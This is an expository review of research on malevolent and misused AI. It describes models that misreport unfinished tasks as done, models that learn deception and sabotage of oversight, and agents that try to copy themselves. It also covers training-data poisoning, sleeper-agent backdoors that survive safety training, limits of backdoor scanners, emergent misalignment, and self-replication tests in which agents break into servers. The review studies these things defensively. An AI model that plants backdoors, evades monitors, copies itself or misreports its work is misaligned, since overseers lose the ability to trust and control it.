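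The orthogonality thesis matters in practice only if someone gives the AI a harmful goal. Pistono and Yampolskiy suggest that the designer could build the goal in from the start, or a customer could obtain a finished superintelligence and supply the goal ("just add your own goals"). Yampolskiy had written in 2015 that such ready-made software was quite likely to arrive.

Ready-made software partly answers the objection about competence, because the customer would need much less skill than a designer. It would also let many more people try. But a customer who adds a harmful goal has to take the rest of the software largely as it comes and cannot build in every possible fault, so the worst-case argument no longer applies. This is misuse of software whose maker may have had good intentions and installed safeguards. The argument assumes a very skilled designer, free to include every fault, when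 it explains why malevolent AI would be so dangerous, but it assumes an unskilled customer when it explains why so many people could create it.

### How people responded in 2016

Some coverage made the work sound more alarming than it was. The World Economic Forum republished Yampolskiy's article from The Conversation as *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, although neither the article nor the paper describes anyone building one. SiliconANGLE compared malevolent AI to "a computer virus on steroids".

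*How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, an article from MIT Technology Review, was closer to what the paper contains. According to the article, the paper's key point was that a malevolent AI would most likely emerge only in certain environments. That summary is fair, and it exposes a weakness in the paper, which describes social conditions such as secrecy and missing oversight but has little about how a system built for harm would differ technically from any other. Withholding some details was probably responsible, but it means readers can't use the paper to check whether a malicious designer really could include every fault.

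Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* objected that the paper's worst harms were no worse than what people had already done or threatened to do to themselves. This is true of propaganda, coups and nuclear war, but less convincing for the most extreme harms in the paper's ranking, which include the destruction of much of the Solar System. A familiar harm can also become worse if it becomes cheaper to carry out or requires fewer people.

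The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point two months before the paper appeared, in an Econlib post (2016) replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan thought it plausible that AI systems might be dangerously "un-nice", but only because many governments would make them that way on purpose. He found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AI made him slightly less worried, given the part human error and passion have played in nuclear politics.

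Caplan accepts that people will build AI for harm but rejects the conclusion that this is a new kind of danger. Whether he is right depends on how much power AI gives them. A repressive government needs soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders, and AI might let it manage with far fewer.

### From possibility to frequency

An argument that shows only that malevolent AI is possible can still draw attention to neglected dangers. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a broad survey, found that researchers had underexplored some risks, including viruses that use narrow AI. Its authors suggest that some risks drop out of discussion because others are more fashionable, but they left the risks' relative probability for future work.

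Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predicted that both AI failures and premeditated malevolent AI incidents would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to the capability of AI. They support this with a timeline of 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016, which they describe as an exponential trend. Ten of the 16 date from the last two years of the timeline. The entries range from a fatal self-driving car crash to a champion-level program losing a game of Go.

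The timeline excludes failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts, so it contains no malevolent incidents from which to project a trend. It is at most evidence about accidents, and some of the increase in those may reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage.

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, still treated malicious design as hypothetical. It took research that security specialists had done with good intentions and imagined malicious people doing such work instead. It called this a "downward counterfactual", meaning a way events could have turned out worse than they did.

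## Later accounts that put human users at the centre

In February 2017, nine months after Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. A year later, 26 authors, including Yampolskiy, published the results as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report covered what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, and largely set superintelligence aside.

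*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. The definition covers weapons built for harm, but many of the report's examples involve ordinary products. In one fictional scenario, an assassin pays cash for a commercial cleaning robot and uses it to carry a bomb to a finance minister. Shops in the Berlin area sell several hundred robots of the same make every week, so the police can't trace the buyer.

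### Why ordinary AI could make attacks worse

Brundage and colleagues sorted the dangers into three domains: digital, physical and political security. Digital threats include hacking and data poisoning. Physical threats include armed drones and attacks that make driverless cars crash. Political threats include mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and fake videos of politicians. The domains overlap, since someone might hack a car for political reasons.

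"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation" (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change what a typical attack looks like. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away money or information, shows how an existing threat could expand. Generic phishing emails rarely work, but they cost so little that criminals profit anyway. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim, works better but takes skilled labour. If software can research the victims and write the messages, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people. More criminals can then afford the attack, and people who were once not worth the effort become targets. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to match each recipient's interests, and many recipients clicked on the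 links.

New threats could come from using AI for tasks that people can't do unaided, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, or from exploiting weaknesses in the defenders' own AI. A few altered pixels in an image of a stop sign might lead a driverless car to misread it, and if many vehicles run the same software, one attack could make them all fail at once.

Brundage and colleagues expected typical attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and to exploit weaknesses in AI systems more often. They also suggested that autonomous weapons might make people more willing to attack, because the attacker doesn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim. They pointed out that military drone operators, who do have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This shows that watching is distressing, but it is weaker evidence that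 distress stops people from attacking, since the operators had carried out their missions.

Little of this requires AI that is more intelligent than a person. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, a University of Cambridge press release about the work, includes a warning about AI that is "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour." A program that writes worse scam emails than a good con artist could still do more damage if it writes far more of them.

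In 2018 these were still forecasts. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but noted that AI's role in a successful attack might be hard to detect. They cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

### Who is guilty when software commits the act

A user-centred account works best when a person has a harmful purpose and the software helps carry it out. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) examined cases in which software could cause harm that no person intended. They reviewed research on crimes that would probably not have happened without AI, and left out speculation that had no support from science or evidence. They relied on two experiments, one of which was ZeroFox's. In the other, computer scientists simulated a financial market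 and found that trading programs could learn to profit by placing deceptive orders.

Suppose a firm deploys a program like that and tells it only to make money. A crime in English law normally requires a guilty act, which someone must commit voluntarily, and many crimes also require a guilty mind, such as an intention to commit the act or knowledge that it could happen. The program placed the false orders, but people disagree about whether software can act voluntarily. The firm's managers can, but they may not have known what the program would do, so perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

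King and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that this gives people a reason not to find out what their software is doing, because knowing less makes it easier to deny liability. Pistono and Yampolskiy had listed criminals who want an AI to take responsibility in their place, and this is one way that could happen.

Legislators could hold whoever deployed the system liable even without fault, as they increasingly do for faulty products. But some lawyers object that intention or knowledge is central to what justifies condemning someone under criminal law. For serious offences, a compromise could produce a sentence that is too light for the victim and still unfair to the defendant.

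Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, study agents that break into computer systems, normally to test their defences. Unlike a conventional hacking tool, which does roughly what its operator tells it to, these agents choose many of their own actions, so responsibility spreads among the user, the developer of the tool and the company that trained the underlying model. Their effects are also harder to limit in advance, and using them takes much less skill. Happe and colleagues argue that security professionals could cope with any one of these changes by tightening control elsewhere, but not with all of them together.

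*The New Actor*, an article in a criminology journal, goes further and treats AI as a fourth actor in crime, alongside the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system. This is a fair description of software that can play several roles, but it doesn't solve the legal problem, because calling a program an actor doesn't give courts anyone new to punish.

### Ranking the threats

Also in February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) brought together 31 people for two days to rank crimes that AI might make possible, mostly within 15 years. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the police, defence and other parts of government, and seven from companies. Working in small groups, they rated each crime on four criteria: the harm it would do, the criminal's gain (money, terror or anything else the criminal wanted), how achievable it was, and how hard it would be to stop.

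The organisers averaged the groups' ratings and combined them into one score:

*severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of stopping it) and (harm + criminal gain)*

Because severity is the lower of the two sums, a crime must be both feasible and damaging to rank highly. If a crime scores +3 for harm and gain but −2 for feasibility, its severity is −2. A superintelligence built to kill everyone would presumably get the highest rating for harm and still rank near the bottom, because the organisers thought AI with such general abilities was a distant prospect.

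The final list had 18 threats. According to University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video of real people) were the most serious. Five of the top six either affected society broadly, as fake content does, or could be automated to operate at scale. The other was the use of driverless vehicles in terrorist attacks.

The exercise improved on the 2016 paper's ranking, which included no probabilities, because participants rated harm and feasibility separately. But the scores are only relative, because participants had to spread the 18 crimes along a bell-shaped grid with few at either end. Some crimes would have been rated severe even if all of them were trivial. The participants were also mostly British, and the organisers had drawn up the initial list of crimes.

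### Malicious use in the 2026 International AI Safety Report

By the end of 2025 there was far more evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses it. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, the second in a series that governments started at a summit in 2023. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks, which come from widespread use and include effects on jobs and human autonomy. The malicious use category covers fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

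The UCL group's top threat is now well documented. In one study, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But nobody knows how common most of these harms are, because the evidence comes largely from incident databases and victims are often too embarrassed or afraid to report what happened.

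The evidence on manipulation is much weaker outside the laboratory than in it. In one experiment, a conversation with an AI system shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for a conversation with another person. But AI-generated material accounts for only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting propaganda in front of people often costs more than producing it. The 2018 argument about falling costs therefore applies best to attacks like spear phishing, where skilled labour was the main expense.

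Bengio and colleagues describe a cybersecurity competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI company reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but Happe and colleagues cite one from July 2026, in which a language model ran an entire ransomware operation. It is still hard to tell how much AI has increased the total number of attacks, since better detection could explain part of the rise.

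Most of the evidence on biological weapons concerns knowledge. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. A novice would still need equipment and materials, so scores on tests of knowledge don't measure how much a model would help a novice make a weapon.

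### From secret builders to ordinary users

| | Papers of 2015 and 2016 | Studies of 2018 to 2020 | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | People who build a malevolent AI, and then the AI | People who use or attack AI systems; sometimes software that no one directed to commit a crime | Mainly criminals and state-linked groups using general-purpose AI |
| **Ability assumed** | Far beyond human in the worst cases | Available or plausible within 5 to 15 years | What models could do by late 2025 |
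| **How the authors measure harm** | Their own ranking of outcomes | Scenarios, a few experiments and expert ratings | Experiments, surveys and reported incidents |
| **Remedies** | Expert oversight, open source code, criminal law | Security testing, care over publication, better defences | Testing, layered safeguards, incident reporting, preparing society for failures |

The people involved changed less than they appear to in the table, since the 2016 list already included criminals, hackers and governments. But Pistono and Yampolskiy mostly imagined them building a dangerous system, while later writers expected them to buy, download or subvert one, which far more people can do.

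This difference helps explain why the advice on openness nearly reversed. Pistono and Yampolskiy worried that closed source code would hide a malicious developer from outside experts. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, and whether companies could let customers use a model without seeing its technical details. They recognised the benefits of openness and left both questions for further research. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Publishing code helps outsiders catch a dishonest developer but also helps dishonest users, so the right policy depends partly on which is the greater danger.

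Some safety measures that work against accidents are useless against malice. Many developers want a person to approve an agent's important actions. Happe and colleagues note that this can stop an honest user from causing accidental damage, but an attacker will approve the attack.

### The missing superintelligence

The idea of a superintelligence made to do harm persisted to some extent. Brundage and colleagues' conclusion briefly discussed very capable systems with a "just add your own goals" property, much like the ready-made software that Yampolskiy had predicted in 2015. They thought such systems might cause unprecedented damage and that preparation should begin early. But their main analysis excluded anything beyond the five-year limit, and King and colleagues' rule against unsupported speculation largely excluded such systems too.

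Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control at length but treat it as a malfunction. They also describe tampering, in which someone interferes with an AI system's development to give it a backdoor or a hidden objective. This resembles the insider sabotage in Yampolskiy's 2015 table. Some researchers fear that a small group could use tampering to gain secret influence over very capable systems, while others expect security measures to prevent this. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether tampering would work in practice.

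The omission was reasonable in studies of near-term crime. Unlike the 2016 scenarios, the 2018 forecasts were specific enough for later events to support or contradict them, and they drew attention to fraud and hacking that police and companies could act against.

But a five-year limit leaves out later developments, and judgements of what is plausible can date quickly. King and colleagues wrote that no social media bot could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people that it is human, and dismissed claims to the contrary as hype. Bengio and colleagues cite a later study in which people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes judged it human 77% of the time. A capability's absence in 2018 is therefore a poor reason to ignore it now.

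Dividing malicious use from malfunctions also makes it easy to overlook one of the 2016 paper's concerns, that a developer might deliberately build a system to escape control. People who design safeguards against misuse generally assume that the developer is honest, and people who work on loss of control generally assume that the developer wants to stay in control.

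## Experiments in which AI systems were made harmful

In 2015 Yampolskiy argued that someone might make a safe AI system dangerous by reversing its goal, giving it bad data or sabotaging it before release. Researchers have since done versions of all three to working systems, in one case by accident.

### Reversing the objective

In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in ways that people liked. Human labellers compared samples of its writing, and a second model learned from their choices to give each new sample a score, called the reward. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to earn higher rewards.

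OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 was trained to produce the text people rated lowest. This mistake would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model's writing close to normal text, so the output stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

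This resembles Yampolskiy's example of a hacker who reverses the goal of a cancer-curing system, except that his hacker acts after the system's release. A language model like GPT-2 uses the reward only during training, so a hacker who reversed its sign later would have to retrain the model for the change to have any effect. The threat is more direct for software that uses a score while running, as some drug-discovery programs do.

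The drug developer Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experimented with making its own software harmful after a Swiss arms control conference invited it to speak about misuse. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two co-authors published the result in 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software normally penalised toxic molecules, and the company made it reward them instead. It generated 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, gives the computing time as under six hours. Some of the molecules were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with higher predicted toxicity.

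In both cases, people had taught the system what to avoid, and the reversal made it pursue those things instead. GPT-2 wrote explicit text because of an instruction meant to discourage it. A more accurate measure of harm therefore makes a system safer in normal use but more dangerous if someone reverses the measure.

### Why a candidate molecule is far from a weapon

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules. The software only predicted their toxicity, and such predictions tend to be less reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from. Known weapons appeared among the results, which suggests that the predictions had some value but doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be as poisonous as predicted. The experiment is much better evidence that someone can easily redirect the software than that its suggestions would work.

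Anyone who wanted to use a candidate molecule would first have to make it, and a list of molecules doesn't provide the skills, materials or equipment to do so. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by an expert group at the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, reports that people have been held back in the past by the need for practical experience of fixing failed reactions and producing larger quantities, as well as for ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers.

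The new structures may not be the most useful ones to an attacker. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) point out that traditional agents are easier to produce than new ones because chemists already know how to make them. (Cédric Invernizzi, a co-author, had also worked on the 2022 experiment.) A new molecule wouldn't provide a legal loophole either, since a toxic chemical used as a weapon still counts as a chemical weapon.

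The practical barriers may fall. The OPCW group writes that AI tools can now help plan how to make a molecule, and that automated laboratories can run experiments for remote users. Both reduce the need for hands-on skill. But most automated laboratories are still in advanced research settings, and the group treats their misuse as something to monitor.

### Poisoning the training data

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker poisoning this text controlled a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so they should be harder to poison under this assumption. To poison 0.1% of the text for a model that learns from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the average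 length in the experiment below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data hardly affected whether an attack worked. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

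The planted behaviour was almost harmless. The model produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and otherwise wrote normally. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the model further. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token is. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

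Souly and colleagues then trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw the phrase. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In a third experiment, they used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse when it saw the phrase. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

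The third experiment is the closest to real misuse, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the web. Companies often get this data from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate one. Souly and colleagues note that there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web text.

The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models are trained on more text, which gives an attacker more places to insert the same small number of documents. That is reasonable for the sizes they tested, but the largest had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also don't know whether teaching a model a complicated behaviour would take more documents than making it produce gibberish.

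The biggest gap in the research is what happens after the poisoning. When the researchers continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the behaviour slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies add later, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect both the text and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents.

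### Backdoors and safety training

An insider at an AI company can train a backdoor into a model directly, without relying on the company's software to collect particular web pages. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained backdoors into models this way. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the models behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared and then misbehaved, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour. People call such models sleeper agents.

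A likely reason is that safety training corrects only behaviour that appears during training. If the phrase never comes up there, the model doesn't misbehave and there is nothing to correct.

Together, this result and the one about 250 documents do not show that a stranger can plant a permanent backdoor by publishing a few web pages. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they did not plant them in the first stage of training, when models learn from web text. Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors at that stage in 2024, and their results suggest that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish can survive later training. However, their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had learned from less text than is usual for their size. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

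Despite the 2024 result, specialised training can help remove backdoors, though ordinary safety training is unreliable against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour. The method improved removal in the models tested, without anyone having to know the trigger phrase.

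### Finding a backdoor

Most recent work has tried to detect backdoors. Microsoft built a scanner for open-weight models that relies partly on their tendency to memorise some of their training data. Models with backdoors are especially likely to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner extracts some of this text, looks for suspicious phrases and checks whether they have an unusual effect on the model. It doesn't need to know the phrase or the behaviour in advance.

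Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

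The scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response. Microsoft says that open-ended responses, such as writing insecure code in many different programs, are harder to detect, although it reports promising early results. A saboteur would probably have more use for insecure code than for a fixed sentence. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model that a company runs on its own computers.

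Other methods detect a backdoor only after the model has started to misbehave. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) presents a system that compares a model's answers with examples of its safe behaviour and regularly tests the model on questions with known answers. On a model with a known backdoor, the system was 92.5% accurate, and all of its errors were missed detections rather than false positives. It could limit the damage from a backdoor.

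Some researchers examine a model's internal activity instead. In one set of tests on sleeper agents, simple classifiers used this activity to tell when a model was about to misbehave. They ranked a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. The classifiers worked even when their training examples contained no sign of the hidden phrase that triggers the misbehaviour, so it may be possible to detect the behaviour without knowing the phrase.

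*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoored models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some internal features identified the sequence almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, though suppressing certain other features could stop it. Disabling the features that detect the sequence might therefore leave the backdoor working.

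Findings also differ on how exact the phrase has to be. Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions often set off a backdoor too, which would make it easier to find by trial and error. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly behaved normally when given a similar-looking phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested another detection method on a publicly available copy of the sleeper-agent design. The method produced prompts close in meaning to the real phrase, but none set off the backdoor. These prompts would give an investigator a good clue, but a tester who only watched for bad output would have seen nothing wrong.

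### Narrow training that causes broad harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, which they had adapted from the sleeper-agent research. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. This is almost the opposite of a backdoor, which confines bad behaviour to one condition.

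Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it didn't depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about one subject at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, then asked each resulting model 44 questions on other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

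An AI grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. An answer that expressed a desire for more power did not count on that basis alone. The researchers also read samples of the high-scoring answers to confirm that most of them were misaligned.

In control experiments, models fine-tuned on correct advice or secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning by itself was not the cause. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, because of problems in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the normal version, so safety training neither caused the effect nor protected against it.

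Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The grading may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obviously wrong advice were more likely to give absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent.

Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model very little information about how to behave. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains something like it.

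Researchers found ten features inside GPT-4o that strongly affected misalignment. The most important was active when the model processed text associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Because changing the feature changed the behaviour, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It suggests that the model learned to act like a bad character in general, including by giving the bad advice about cars that such a character would give.

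The effect has limits. Fine-tuning a model on about 200 good examples after the insecure code removed the misalignment completely. Most of the bad advice was also artificial, because GPT-4o had written it. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks didn't become broadly misaligned either, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Those changes may be more worrying than a model talking about bank robbery, because developers do train models on programming tasks.

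Emergent misalignment also doesn't affect all of a model's answers equally. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The result of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on the original model, not only on the bad data.

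These results complicate the earlier objection that a malicious developer would struggle to give an AI system the exact goals they wanted. Making a model generally malicious seems quite easy. But a model that suggests crimes to anyone who asks how to make money is easy to notice and probably not much use to a criminal. Someone with a particular target would still need a more precise method, such as a backdoor.

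### Altered models outside the laboratory

The experiments make Yampolskiy's claims about bad data and sabotage much more credible. Someone who controls a model's training can make it harmful with a modest number of examples, and anyone with the necessary skill and computing power has that control over an open-weight model. The evidence that an outsider could do the same only by publishing text on the web is weaker, because nobody in these experiments took an attack from a web page to a finished product that did damage.

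Detection tests like Microsoft's can't show whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a model outside a laboratory. Microsoft planted the backdoors in its test models, so its 88% success rate is not evidence of how many models on public websites have one. The lack of known victims doesn't prove that there are none, because a good backdoor does nothing until the right phrase appears, and even then the user might take the result for an ordinary mistake.

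Scanning public collections of models would help, but rare backdoors would be hard to pick out. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 models had a backdoor. A scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean models would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and someone would have to investigate all of them.

Such attacks might be uncommon. A criminal who wants help from an AI system can usually misuse an existing model, which is much simpler than corrupting one for other people. A backdoor is useful mainly when the victim runs that particular model, the attacker can get the trigger phrase into its input, and the model can do something valuable in response. An attacker may gain little from a model that only chats. An agent is a more attractive target, but Souly and colleagues left the study of backdoors in agents to future work.

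## Laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves

A corrupted model does harm only on the computers where someone runs it. A model that could install itself on other computers wouldn't have that limit. It would also be hard to shut down, because people would have to find and disable every copy. Self-replication here means that an AI system sets up a working copy of a model, with the software that runs it, on another computer. (Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, also uses the term for models that reproduce by training offspring, which is a different subject.)

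Headlines about self-replication tend to merge three achievements:

1. copying a model to a machine that the system already has permission to use
2. breaking into another machine and installing a model there
3. keeping the copies running for a long time while people try to remove them

Copying a model mostly requires installing software correctly. Breaking into a machine also depends on how well its owner has protected it, and survival depends on what defenders do once they notice. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots attacked other computers and some copied themselves. However, the most successful one installed another company's model, and the researchers did not test survival.

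The tests mainly measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try without being told to. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, call these capability and propensity. The evidence on propensity is mixed. They cite Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao (2025), who found that more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

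### Copying to a machine the system can already use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded 50% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 90% of the time, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work. The commentary also found some statistical gaps. The models put their copies on a separate file system, which is not necessarily on another computer.

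In March 2025 the Fudan team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which tested 32 models, each set up as an agent. The researchers told each system to copy itself into a new container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves much like a separate computer. They supplied the login details but no instructions for the remaining steps, so the system had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, install missing software and start everything in the right order. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

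Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. The best two each succeeded seven times. One model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark tended to copy themselves more often, with a correlation of 0.69. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of any one model's ability, so seven successes are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%.

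OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of this task and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to bring out the models' full ability. They may be right, but the companies measured something slightly different, such as whether a model could install a different, smaller model. Pan and colleagues concentrated on open-weight models because a model that customers can reach only through its maker's servers has no access to its own files.

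The main weakness of the Fudan test is that the system didn't have to break into anything. The paper's definition of self-replication covers only a target device that the system "has access to", and both containers were on the same physical server. The study is good evidence that models can do a fiddly installation job without help, but it is almost no evidence about whether they could get onto a stranger's computer.

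### RepliBench and the parts of the problem

In 2025 the AI Security Institute took the opposite approach and tested many separate skills without joining them together. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the model elsewhere, and keeping it running there for long periods. They built 20 groups of tasks to measure these. (The institute's web pages give the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in others.)

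The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups, but only 9 in their hardest versions. To pass, it needed a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a fairly low bar, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a model trying to escape notice might not get that many.

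The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting computers from a cloud provider. They struggled to get past identity checks, to extract weights from systems with realistic security, and to set up copies that would keep running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded on many of the components and were improving rapidly.

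The models' failures support a stronger conclusion about the threat than success would have. If every ability is necessary, a model that lacks one probably can't replicate, but a model that has them all might still fail to combine them, according to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* page. However, the scores may understate what the models could do, because some refused to continue after detecting that they were in a simulation, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

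The result also becomes outdated quickly. Air and colleagues report that the success rate in the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, published a study by Air and colleagues that was the first to combine hacking and copying. The researchers gave an agent the address of a web server with a security flaw, but didn't tell it what the flaw was. They told it to break in and install a working copy of a model and its software. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

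| Model | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
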